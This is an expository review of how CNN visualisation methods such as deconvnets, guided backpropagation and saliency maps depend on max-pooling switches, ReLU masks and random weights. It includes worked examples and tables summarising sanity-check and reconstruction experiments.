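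Removing the cause is another option. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) worked with networks designed so that the filter W(x) for each image can serve as the explanation. On chest X-rays, these explanations had a visible grid over them, which Arya and colleagues traced to convolutions with a stride of 2. They changed the stride to 1 and shrank the maps separately, using either Zhang's blur or a method that removes fine detail with a Fourier transform. Both methods removed the grid.

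Removing max pooling got rid of the grid in the explanations and made them look much cleaner, but it did not clearly make the network rely more on the diseased area. For a ResNet-50 that detects pneumonia, the overlap between the explanation and the boxes marking the disease rose from 4.7% to about 10%, but the share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24% to between 20% and 21%. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

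### Average and max pooling with noisy images

The choice of pooling affects the feature maps as well as the backward pictures. If a pooling window covers a flat part of an image, its four responses should all be 0. When random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each response, their average has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their maximum has an expected value of about 1.03, because it is always the response that the noise raised most. Max pooling can therefore make a noisy blank wall look like a weak detection in the feature map.

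In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters in practice by training ResNet-50 on five datasets with three types of pooling near the start of the network, then evaluating it on images with added noise. "Skipping" means keeping one position from each window.

| Dataset | Max pooling | Skipping | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
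| Everyday objects | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling had the highest accuracy on all five datasets. Its advantage ranged from 16 points for aircraft to less than one for birds, where the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Max pooling and skipping had similar accuracy on most of the datasets, so most of the benefit came from averaging the noise away rather than from avoiding the maximum. These figures are for noisy images only and do not show which pooling is best for clean ones.

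### Whether pooling changes the learned filters

None of this shows that the filters themselves differ. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether they do in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018) by training networks that were identical except for how they shrank their feature maps. On CIFAR-10, they compared max pooling, average pooling, skipping, and strided convolutions with and without ReLU, with five training runs for each. On ImageNet, they compared max pooling with strided convolutions followed by ReLU.

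They measured how rough each layer's filters were by adding up the differences between neighbouring weights and dividing by the total size of the weights:

```
roughness = sum of |weight - neighbouring weight| / sum of |weight|
```

A filter with nine equal weights scores 0. The edge kernel from earlier, with (-1, 0, 1) in every row, scores 1 because its differences and the absolute values of its weights both add up to 6. A checkerboard of 1s and -1s scores 24 / 9 = 2.67. The random filters at the start of training scored about 1.87.

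Training made the filters smoother in every network, and they ended up similarly smooth whichever way the network shrank its maps. Smooth filters probably provide some of the tolerance to small changes in an image that people had credited to pooling. A smooth filter responds similarly when a pattern moves slightly, because its neighbouring weights are similar. When Ruderman and colleagues started networks with artificially smoothed random filters, they were less sensitive to distorted images. In a separate test with handwritten digits, training on more strongly distorted examples led to smoother filters.

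Before training, networks with max pooling were less sensitive to distortion than networks without it. Training made them more sensitive, and they ended up with nearly the same sensitivity at each layer as the networks without pooling. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling provides too much stability at first, and that training has to undo some of it. This helps explain why Springenberg and colleagues could remove pooling with so little loss of accuracy.

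However, the result depends on the task. When Ruderman and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, so that the networks could only memorise them, the smoothness of the filters depended largely on the type of downsampling. With real labels, the task seems to affect smoothness more than the downsampling does.

Zhang used the same measure and found a difference that remained after training. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, adding a blur after max pooling made the learned filters smoother throughout the network, and a stronger blur made them smoother still. The two findings are compatible if a wide blur affects training more than the 2×2 average that Ruderman and colleagues tested. The filters may become smoother because blurring a feature map makes its fine detail less useful to the network, so training is less likely to produce filters that respond to that detail.

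Smoothness is a coarse description, since a horizontal and a vertical edge detector have the same score. The third-layer stripes in the all-convolutional network suggest that removing pooling might change where a pattern appears without changing the filters' smoothness. Testing this would require comparing the filters, layer by layer, in two ImageNet networks that differ only in their pooling.

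## What the recorded pooling positions contribute

A deconvnet's picture depends on the neuron a researcher chooses and on the switches from a photograph that excited it. Researchers use these pictures to learn about neurons, so it matters how much of a picture comes from the neuron. Two experiments from 2016 examined this. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the information recorded from a photograph and changed the neuron. In *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, de La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues discarded the neurons' responses and tried to rebuild photographs from the switches alone.

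### A picture with two inputs

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe every layer in the same way. On the forward pass, a layer turns its input x into an output y and saves a record r. On the backward pass, the reversed layer combines a returning signal y' with that record to produce x':

```
forward:     x       →   y, r
backward:    y', r   →   x'
```

For max pooling, r is the switches. For ReLU, it is the mask. A convolution needs no record, because its backward step is the same for every image. Chaining all the backward steps together gives:

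```
picture = F(e, r)
```

Here e is the selector, a list with a 1 for the chosen neuron and a 0 for every other neuron in its layer. The record r now covers all the layers, and the network's weights are built into F. In a deconvnet, r contains only the switches, because the backward ReLU rule doesn't use the masks.

The picture describes the neuron if it changes a lot with e and little with r, and the photograph if it changes mostly with r.

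This framework also gives a family of related methods. The reversed network can put a pooled value back at its switch or at the centre of its window. It can apply the ReLU masks or ignore them, and it can rectify the returning signal or leave its negative values alone. These three choices make eight variants, three of which already had names:

| | Masks and rectifying | Rectifying only | Masks only | Neither |
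|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values return to their switches | guided backpropagation | deconvnet | saliency map | unnamed |
| Values return to the centre | unnamed | unnamed | unnamed | unnamed |

Mahendran and Vedaldi call the version in the first column DeSaliNet, but it uses the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. Two of the variants in the bottom row use neither switches nor masks, so they produce the same image for a given neuron regardless of the input photograph.

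Mahendran and Vedaldi applied all eight variants to a photograph of a trilobite, each time projecting the neuron that had responded most strongly. The object's edges appeared only in the four variants that rectify the returning signal. Adding the masks made the edges considerably sharper, while adding the switches improved them only slightly. The variant with masks and rectification but no switches produced an arguably crisper image than the deconvnet, which uses switches.

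### Changing the neuron

To find out how much e matters, Mahendran and Vedaldi passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet, saved r and kept it fixed. They then made pictures with three selectors: the neuron that had responded most strongly, a randomly chosen neuron, and a mixture of all the neurons with random, non-negative weights. They did this for the last pooling layer and for the final layer, where each neuron stands for one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

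The pictures barely changed, especially in the final layer. A neuron for an unrelated category produced nearly the same picture of a house as the most active neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that these pictures depend mainly on r and are poor direct descriptions of individual neurons, particularly deep ones.

Pictures from different layers covered different areas, but this reflects the size of the receptive field. In a separate test with VGG-16, brightening the faint parts of a picture showed that it extended much further than it had seemed to, and it extended about as far when the filters were randomised. A picture that fades out around a dog's head is therefore weak evidence that the neuron does not respond to the rest of the dog.

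Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the similarity by eye and reported the same result for the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the saliency map. Later measurements support them on the first two methods but not the third. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie, Zhang and Patel, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, made pictures for two randomly chosen categories. In VGG-16, the average distance between the two pictures was much larger for the saliency map than for the other methods. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, also found that plain gradients change with the category.

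The disagreement about saliency maps may come partly from how noisy they are. Two maps with specks in different places within the same region of the photograph would look alike on a printed page but differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel.

### Why the neuron has so little effect

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) studied layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a category's score and divides it among the neurons below according to their contributions. The pictures for a network's three most probable categories were almost identical, and so was one for ten categories picked at random. They argue that the recorded masks and switches cause this similarity because they determine which neurons can receive a share of the score, and these neurons are the same for every category.

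Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation because a saliency map uses the same masks and switches, yet changes with the category. They attribute the similarity to the loss of negative signals. They prove that, under certain conditions, methods that pass back only positive contributions make the signals from different neurons converge on a single pattern as they pass through more layers.

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation rectify the signal, so that proof does not cover them directly, but a small example based on Nie and colleagues' analysis shows how a similar problem arises. Suppose that two units in a lower layer produce nearly the same picture of a photograph, with the values (10, 9, 1) and (10, 8, 2) at three pixels. Category A has a weight of 1 for the first unit and -1 for the second, and category B has the opposite weights. The resulting pictures are:

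| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the negative signal | (0, 1, -1) | (0, -1, 1) |
| Replacing it with 0 | (10, 9, 1) | (10, 8, 2) |

The categories get similar pictures without the negative signal, because the part that the two units share dominates. Keeping the negative signal cancels out that shared part, so the pictures become opposites. Nie and colleagues argue that units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer (where every unit connects to all the responses below) give nearly the same picture when the method rectifies the signal.

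Gu and colleagues are probably right that the recorded pooling positions account for much of the picture that neurons share, but the positions can't be the only cause. The picture stops depending on the neuron when the method also drops the negative signals that would have cancelled the shared part.

Gu and colleagues' own remedy is to make one picture for a category and another for everything except that category, subtract the second from the first, and keep the positive values. In the example, subtracting category B's rectified picture from category A's gives (0, 1, -1), which becomes (0, 1, 0). This recovers a difference between the categories, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the two original pictures still have the same problem.

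### Position without strength

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the recorded information to phase in a Fourier transform. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of striped waves. Each wave has an amplitude (the strength of its stripes) and a phase (where the bright stripes fall). Replacing the amplitudes with random numbers but keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image recognisable.

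Changing a wave's phase moves it sideways. Moving it by half a cycle also reverses its sign:

```
original:                 1   0  -1   0   1   0  -1   0
moved by half a cycle:   -1   0   1   0  -1   0   1   0
```

Phase here covers both the position and the sign of a response. In a reversed network, the pooling switches supply the positions, and rectification keeps the returning signal non-negative, like the forward responses after ReLU. Neither supplies the strength of a response. Mahendran and Vedaldi randomised a photograph's Fourier amplitudes and showed the result beside deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures made from a random mixture of neurons. All of these images preserved the photograph's outlines.

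The comparison between switches and Fourier phases is only an analogy. The amplitudes and phases of a Fourier transform can vary independently, but a switch depends on strengths, because it records which response in a window was strongest. A separate experiment supports the idea that strengths can matter little. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained networks to reconstruct photographs from the responses in each layer of AlexNet. They then set all the nonzero responses in a layer to the same value, so that only the pattern of active units remained. This hardly affected reconstructions from the first fully connected layer, while setting a random half of the responses to zero did more damage.

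### Using the pictures to find objects

Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested whether the pictures could separate an object from its background. They used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with the main object outlined by hand. The photographs covered 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 the networks had learned. For each photograph, they projected the strongest neuron in the final layer and gave the result to GrabCut, a program that turns a rough guess about an object's location into a precise outline. For comparison, they gave GrabCut the same blurry blob for every photograph.

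| Starting guess for GrabCut | Overlap with the object, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG-16 | Pixels labelled correctly, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 57.07% | 56.33% | 82.82% |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57% | 56.25% | 82.31% |
| Deconvnet | 48.26% | 48.16% | 75.85% |
| Fixed blob (no network) | 46.27% | 46.27% | 78.97% |

The deconvnet was only about two percentage points better than the blob on overlap and was worse on the share of pixels labelled correctly. Its picture of a final-layer neuron outlines objects and background almost equally, so it gives GrabCut little help in telling them apart. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that picking out the object requires the ReLU masks as well as the switches.

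The saliency map and guided backpropagation came close to the 57.3% overlap score of an earlier system trained on 60,000 images with boxes drawn around the objects. This result shows that they are useful for finding objects, but it is not evidence that they describe particular neurons. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that both methods highlight whatever prominent object the network has detected, regardless of which neuron they start from.

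The scores also show that a sharper picture isn't necessarily more useful, since guided backpropagation gives much sharper pictures than the saliency map but scored no better. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better with a diffuse guess, because a picture that highlights only an object's outline can leave holes in the middle.

### Rebuilding photographs from switches alone

The neuron-swapping test shows that r dominates the picture, but not how much information r contains. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues measured this for switches by building a network that let only the switches through.

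The encoder, the first half of the network, has three blocks, each with two 3×3 convolutions with ReLU followed by 2×2 max pooling. The decoder, the second half, mirrors the encoder and unpools with the encoder's switches, which record the position of the largest response in each pooling window. A layer between the halves has all its incoming weights fixed at zero, so it outputs the same constants for every photograph. The switches are therefore the only information the decoder receives about a particular photograph.

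De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues used 40,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 categories, resized to 128×128 pixels. They trained the decoder to reproduce the original photograph as closely as possible. They kept the encoder fixed during this stage because a tiny change to its weights usually leaves the switches the same, so there is no gradient to train it with. The encoder's filters were random in some runs and already trained to classify images in others.

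The reconstructions were surprisingly good. Errors in the table are root-mean-square differences between the reconstruction and the original, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Filters in the three blocks | Room in the switches, bits per pixel per colour channel | Error, random encoder | Error, pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 1.75 | 0.1464 | 0.1545 |
| 6, 12, 24 | 1.75 | 0.1387 | 0.1464 |
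| 16, 16, 16 | 3.5 | 0.1210 | 0.1156 |
| 12, 24, 48 | 3.5 | 0.1138 | 0.1206 |
| 32, 32, 32 | 7 | 0.0922 | 0.0950 |
| 24, 48, 96 | 7 | 0.0876 | 0.0915 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 14 | 0.0744 | not reported |
| 48, 96, 192 | 14 | 0.0718 | not reported |

The errors range from about 39 brightness levels down to 18, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues don't report the error of a plain grey image, which would help readers judge the worst results.

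Random filters gave better reconstructions than trained ones in five of the six comparisons. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues suggest that training for classification makes the encoder less sensitive to backgrounds and exact positions. Detailed switches are therefore not a sign that a network has learned anything, because switches from random filters can also carry enough information to rebuild the photograph.

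### Counting the bits

The second column of the table follows from the size of the pooling windows. A 2×2 window has four positions, so recording one of them takes 2 bits. In the first block, each window covers 4 pixels of the image. The maps are half as wide and half as high in the second block, so a window there covers 16 pixels, and in the third block it covers 64. With 8 filters in each block, the total is:

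```
block 1:   8 × 2 / 4    =  4     bits per pixel
block 2:   8 × 2 / 16   =  1
block 3:   8 × 2 / 64   =  0.25
total:                     5.25
```

Each pixel has three colour channels, so this is 1.75 bits per channel, compared with 8 in the original photograph. The 6, 12, 24 design also uses 5.25 bits per pixel (3 + 1.5 + 0.75), but its error is slightly lower. This may be because its deeper switches are more useful, or because its decoder has more filters in those layers.

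This count is an upper limit. If all four responses in a window are 0 after ReLU, they tie, and the software picks a position by a fixed rule. Similar filters also tend to have their largest responses in the same places, so their switches partly repeat one another.

The switches in the two largest networks can hold more bits than the uncompressed photograph, so it is not very surprising that they are enough to rebuild it. The results from the smallest networks are more striking, because their switches can hold less than a quarter as many bits as the photograph and the edges still come out well, though the colours are much duller.

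### What the decoder adds

The switches do not record every property of a photograph. For example, if the encoder has no biases, doubling all its input values doubles every response but leaves every switch unchanged. The decoder therefore has to estimate the overall contrast from what it has learned about typical photographs.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder that made similar guesses. It reconstructed photographs from HOG, a hand-designed description of the edge directions in each small cell of an image. HOG discards most information about absolute brightness, and they computed it from greyscale images, so it contained no colour. The decoder still recovered overall brightness well and often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. Where it could not predict a colour, it sometimes left the area grey.

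This may explain the dull colours in the small networks, which de La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues say they do not fully understand. Dosovitskiy and Brox show that a decoder trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of all the images that fit its input. If the switches fit a red car and a cyan car equally well, the best output is a grey car. More filters narrow the possibilities, which would make the colours stronger.

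A deconvnet has no such training. It sends one response back through fixed filters and can't fill in a likely sky. The reconstructions therefore show how much information the switches contain about a photograph, and a deconvnet's picture may use only part of that information.

### A warning about earlier reconstructions

In *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification* (2016), Zhang, Lee and Lee trained decoders that received both a layer's responses and the recorded pooling positions. With AlexNet, the reconstructions looked almost perfect from every layer, even the final layer of 1,000 category scores. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the responses preserve nearly all the information in a photograph except for the positions lost in max pooling.

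De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues object that the switches might have been enough to produce those reconstructions. AlexNet's pooling windows are 3×3, so each switch has nine possible positions and holds up to 3.17 bits. Its three pooling layers have about 122,000 switches, which together hold up to roughly 2.5 bits per pixel per colour channel. This is between the figures for the smallest networks in the table and the next size up, but the true figure is lower because AlexNet's windows overlap.

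The responses contain some information of their own. Dosovitskiy and Brox gave their AlexNet decoders no switches, and even the reconstructions from the final layer, though blurry, had the right colours and rough positions. Zhang and colleagues' reconstructions from VGG-16's higher layers also became blurry when they replaced the recorded switches with fixed positions. So the switches probably supplied much of the fine detail in the near-perfect pictures. Measuring how much the responses added would require training the AlexNet decoders again with the switches and no responses.

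### Information and sharpness

Two of Mahendran and Vedaldi's results seem to contradict each other. In the trilobite pictures, the switches mattered less for sharpness than the ReLU masks did. But they also trained decoders in the style of Dosovitskiy and Brox, giving them the network's output along with the switches, the masks or both, and there the switches were more useful. If the error with masks alone is 100, the other errors are:

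```
masks alone:          100
switches alone:        64
switches and masks:    54
```

These results are compatible because they measure different things. A trained decoder can learn to use any information in its input, and the error measures how closely its output matches the photograph. The trilobite pictures came from fixed backward rules, and Mahendran and Vedaldi judged how clear they looked. Here is a case where the two measures disagree, using one row of an image that contains an edge:

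| | Row of pixels | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0, 9, 9) | 0 |
| Sharp, but one pixel out of place | (0, 9, 9, 9) | 81 |
| Blurred, but in the right place | (0, 3, 6, 9) | 18 |

The sharp row looks more like the original, but its error is more than four times as large. Dosovitskiy and Brox noticed this when they compared their reconstructions with those from an earlier method by Mahendran and Vedaldi, which were sharper but had larger errors because their colours and small details did not line up with the photograph.

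Capacity doesn't explain the decoders' results either. The masks in AlexNet's convolutional layers hold about 650,000 bits, one per entry, while its switches hold at most about 390,000. VGG-16's masks also have several times the capacity of its switches. The switches may have been more useful because they distinguish between positive responses. For the earlier window with 0 and 27 above 3 and 9, the mask shows only that the top-left response was not positive. Swapping the 27 and the 3 would change the switch but not the mask.

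### The case for the deconvnet

The deconvnet still has a reasonable defence because its switches carry indirect evidence about each feature map. Zeiler and Fergus searched 50,000 photographs and took the switches from the ones that excited each map most. Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledge this, describing r as a second, less direct way of specifying the neuron.

If the nine photographs that activate a map most strongly all show dogs' faces, readers can see that from the photographs alone. The projection is supposed to also show which part of each photograph the map responded to. If another neuron produces the same picture from the same recorded pooling positions, the highlighted parts are not specific to the map.

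The swapping test does not prove that this happened in Zeiler and Fergus's figures. The effect of swapping was strongest in the final layer, but their figures stop at the fifth convolutional layer. The networks were also different. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the standard AlexNet and could not get a copy of Zeiler and Fergus's modified version. They suspect that this difference made their deconvnet pictures less sharp than the published ones.

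The best example of projections that depend on the chosen map as well as the switches is the fifth-layer map that seemed to respond to grass. Its projections left out the objects in the foreground, which would be surprising if the switches alone determined the picture. A test could check this by keeping the switches from those nine photographs and projecting from a different map at the same position. If the projections still showed grass without the objects, they would no longer be good evidence that the first map responds to grass. If the objects appeared instead, the difference would have to come from the choice of map, because the switches were the same.

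## Clear pictures from networks with random weights

A deconvnet's picture barely changes when one neuron is exchanged for another, but that test used a trained network, so the picture might still show what the network as a whole had learned. A network with random weights provides a stricter test because its filters have learned nothing, so if the pictures show what filters have learned, this network should produce noise. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel show that guided backpropagation still produces a recognisable copy of the photograph, as does the deconvnet if the network has max pooling.

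### Why random filters add up to the photograph

Nie and colleagues start with a very simple network. It has one convolutional layer with ReLU, followed by a final layer that gives each category a score. They draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve, centred on 0. If y is a patch of the image, w is a filter and w · y is the filter's response to the patch, a category's score is:

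```
score = sum over all patches and filters of V × ReLU(w · y)
```

V is the final layer's weight for a given filter at a given position. In the backward pass, each method draws copies of the filters over each patch, with each copy multiplied by its V. The methods differ in which V's and which filters they leave out.

A patch with only two pixels, (2, 1), is enough to show what happens. Here are eight filters that point in evenly spaced directions, with their responses to the patch:

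| Filter | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (-1, 1) | (-1, 0) | (-1, -1) | (0, -1) | (1, -1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 2 | 3 | 1 | -1 | -2 | -3 | -1 | 1 |

All eight filters add up to (0, 0). The four with positive responses add up to (3, 1), which points in nearly the same direction as the patch.

The same thing happens with random filters. Any filter is as likely as its exact opposite, so the average of all of them is zero. But a filter and its opposite respond to the patch with opposite signs, and the ReLU mask keeps the one that points towards the patch. The kept filters also point sideways to some extent, but equally often in every sideways direction, so those parts cancel. What remains is a multiple of the patch:

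```
average of (w if w · y > 0, otherwise 0) = 0.4 × c × y / |y|
```

Here c is the standard deviation of the weights, |y| is the length of the patch (the square root of the sum of its squared pixels) and 0.4 is 1/√(2π), rounded. The formula comes from the corrected proof of the image-recovery theorem. Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt, later the lead author of *When Explanations Lie*, for finding an error in their earlier proof.

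The V's also have random signs, so the outcome depends on both choices:

| Method | V's it uses | Filters it uses | Average result at each patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | positive ones | those that respond positively | a multiple of the patch |
| Saliency map | all | those that respond positively | 0, because the V's cancel |
| Deconvnet | positive ones | all | 0, because the filters cancel |

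When the average is 0, only random variation is left. Nie and colleagues show that the saliency map and the deconvnet's picture both approach Gaussian noise as the number of filters grows. Guided backpropagation produces a copy of every patch, and the overlapping copies add up to the image, whichever category the researcher chooses.

The copy is not quite exact, even with unlimited filters. Dividing by |y| makes the patches (2, 1) and (20, 10) contribute equally, so faint parts of the photograph should come out stronger than they were. The theorem assumes that all patches have about the same length, which removes this problem.

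### How many filters it takes

With a limited number of filters, the sideways parts cancel only partly and leave some noise. The number of filters needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of weights in each filter. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand such filters are enough for an error of 0.1. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so a fully connected layer would need about 5,600 times as many units.

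They tested this with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a network with 256 random 7×7 filters and a stride of 2, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of the cat, while the saliency map and the deconvnet produced noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and the photograph reduced to 64×64 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a worse image than it did in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

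The number of filters can't fully explain that last result. The reduced photograph has 12,288 values, so each unit in the fully connected network had 12,288 weights, and there were nearly six times as many units as that. The convolutional network had 64 filters with 147 weights each, so it had less than half as many filters as weights per filter. Overlap between patches probably makes up for this. With 7×7 filters and a stride of 2, each pixel belongs to about 12 patches, and adding their copies of it together averages out more of the noise.

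### Why max pooling changes the deconvnet

The deconvnet gives noise in this network because it uses every filter at every patch, including those that respond negatively. Max pooling removes most of the negative ones. Each response in a 2×2 window is equally likely to be positive or negative, so if the four were independent, all of them would be negative only once in 16 windows. In the other 15, the largest response is positive. Unpooling sends the signal back only to that position, so the deconvnet mostly draws filters that responded positively, as guided backpropagation does. (Neighbouring patches overlap and tend to give responses of the same sign, so the real share of positive winners is somewhat lower.)

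When Nie and colleagues added max pooling to the network with 256 random filters, the deconvnet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise. The results of the other two methods did not change. The pooling switches gave the deconvnet the information about the photograph that the ReLU masks supply in guided backpropagation.

The deconvnet's copy is less accurate for two reasons. A window with no positive responses still has a switch, so the filter drawn there may point away from the patch. Max pooling also discards all but the largest positive response in each window. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the texture-like marks in deconvnet pictures.

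### From random networks to trained ones

Adding random layers makes little difference to the argument, because the signal reaching the first layer's filters still has an approximately Gaussian distribution centred on 0 and so has the same role as the V's. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the saliency map was noise.

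Training breaks the symmetry because trained filters don't point in all directions equally. Most first-layer filters detect edges, so a patch without an edge may get no positive response from any of them and disappear from the picture. Deeper layers remove other kinds of patch. In the trained VGG-16, the pictures kept the cat but lost part of the background. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery.

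To find out which layers remove parts of the photograph from the guided picture, they loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the first layer up to a chosen one and left the later layers random. The more convolutional layers they loaded, the more of the photograph disappeared. Once the fifth block of convolutional layers had its trained weights, it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers were trained or random.

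They also tried the reverse, a fully trained network with random weights in just one layer:

| Layer with random weights | Guided backpropagation's picture |
|---|---|
| First convolution in block 1 | blurry |
| First convolution in block 3 | clear, with much of the background |
| First convolution in block 5 | clear, without the background |

The pictures therefore do depend on learning, mainly in the early layers. They contain much less information about the later layers, which decide between categories.

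The theoretical case is weaker for trained networks than for random ones. Nie and colleagues argued that all the units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer give nearly the same picture, on the grounds that two of the units had very similar weight histograms. But shuffling a unit's weights could completely change what it responds to without changing its histogram.

The experiments on trained networks are more convincing. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed a lot, but the other two methods' pictures hardly changed. The saliency map also changed far more than the other methods' pictures in their comparison of category outputs over 10,000 photographs.

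But that comparison is weak evidence that saliency maps are informative, because the maps for two categories were also far apart in the random VGG-16, where they are only noise.

### Randomising a trained network layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the same idea into a general test for explanation methods. They make a picture from a trained network, then replace the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first. After each step they make the picture again and measure how similar it is to the original. A picture that stays the same can't help anyone find a fault in the network, because it looks the same even when the network no longer works.

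Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The saliency map and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's picture by Grad-CAM's heatmap. They reported that the pictures from these two methods did not change however much of the network they randomised.

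The finding that guided backpropagation's pictures stay the same when a network's weights are randomised was partly due to a programming error. Sixt and colleagues got different pictures when they randomised the early layers, and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the pictures identical. The finding about the last layers holds up. In their test on VGG-16, randomising the last layer left guided backpropagation's picture unchanged.

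Some methods were harder to judge, including one that multiplies the saliency map by the image, pixel by pixel. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the picture from this method still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original. The outline here comes from the image, whatever the gradient is.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation's pictures changed but still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

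Adebayo and colleagues also compared the pictures with the output of an edge detector, which involves no network, and found them strikingly similar. They explain the similarity using a network that has one 3×3 filter and outputs the sum of the positive responses. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine responses around it are positive. In a uniform area all nine have the same sign, so the gradient is constant. It changes only near an edge, so even a saliency map traces outlines in this network. In Nie and colleagues' network, a saliency map gives noise because each response has its own random V.

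### How signals from different categories become the same

Sixt and colleagues wanted to know why so many methods ignore the last layers. They had proved that signals converge when a method passes back only positive contributions. Two signals and one repeated step show how quickly this can happen. In each step, a signal (a, b) becomes (2a + b, a + 2b):

| Step | Signal from category A | Signal from category B | Cosine similarity |
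|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two signals point in the same direction. After three steps, the categories would give almost identical pictures.

To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues sent two random signals back from the final layer and recorded their cosine similarity at each layer. They did this for 200 images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10. For nearly all the methods that change the gradient's rules, including the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, the similarity rose to at least 0.99.

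The main exception was DeepLIFT, which explains how a network's responses to an image differ from its responses to a baseline, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked that influence, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. Because they changed nothing else in the method, this is strong evidence that negative signals keep the explanations for different categories distinct.

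### Objections to the randomisation tests

The strongest criticism of randomisation tests comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They ranked methods by blurring the regions each one highlighted and measuring how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the saliency map on this measure, although it does much worse on randomisation tests.

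Binder and colleagues attribute the disagreement to two faults in the randomisation test. One is that noise raises a method's score. A method that draws random specks gives a different picture each time, so it gets an excellent score without explaining anything. Saliency maps are noisy, which improves their score.

The test's other fault is that randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones working. If the trained layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a good explanation shouldn't highlight the lake before or after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to stay important. Suppose one channel has a response of 10 and another a response of 1, and the next layer gives each a random Gaussian weight. If the stronger channel's contribution is positive, the weaker one has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. A good explanation should therefore keep some of its structure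 after randomisation. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

These are good reasons to distrust high scores, but they are a much weaker defense of guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues' random networks had no trained layers that could preserve anything, yet guided backpropagation still produced an image of the cat.

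Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may both give the right picture. Yona and Greenfeld built a task where the two networks should give different pictures. Each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. One came from a fixed group of five categories, and only that one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained on this task, but highlighted both when the network was untrained.

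Guided backpropagation can therefore reveal something that training has changed. But this result is also consistent with partial image recovery, because baboons were never relevant to the task and the convolutional layers could learn to filter them out for every category. A harder test would use two objects that are both relevant to the task and try to produce a picture of each. Sixt and colleagues point out that most images in standard datasets show a single kind of object, which hides a method's failure to tell categories apart.

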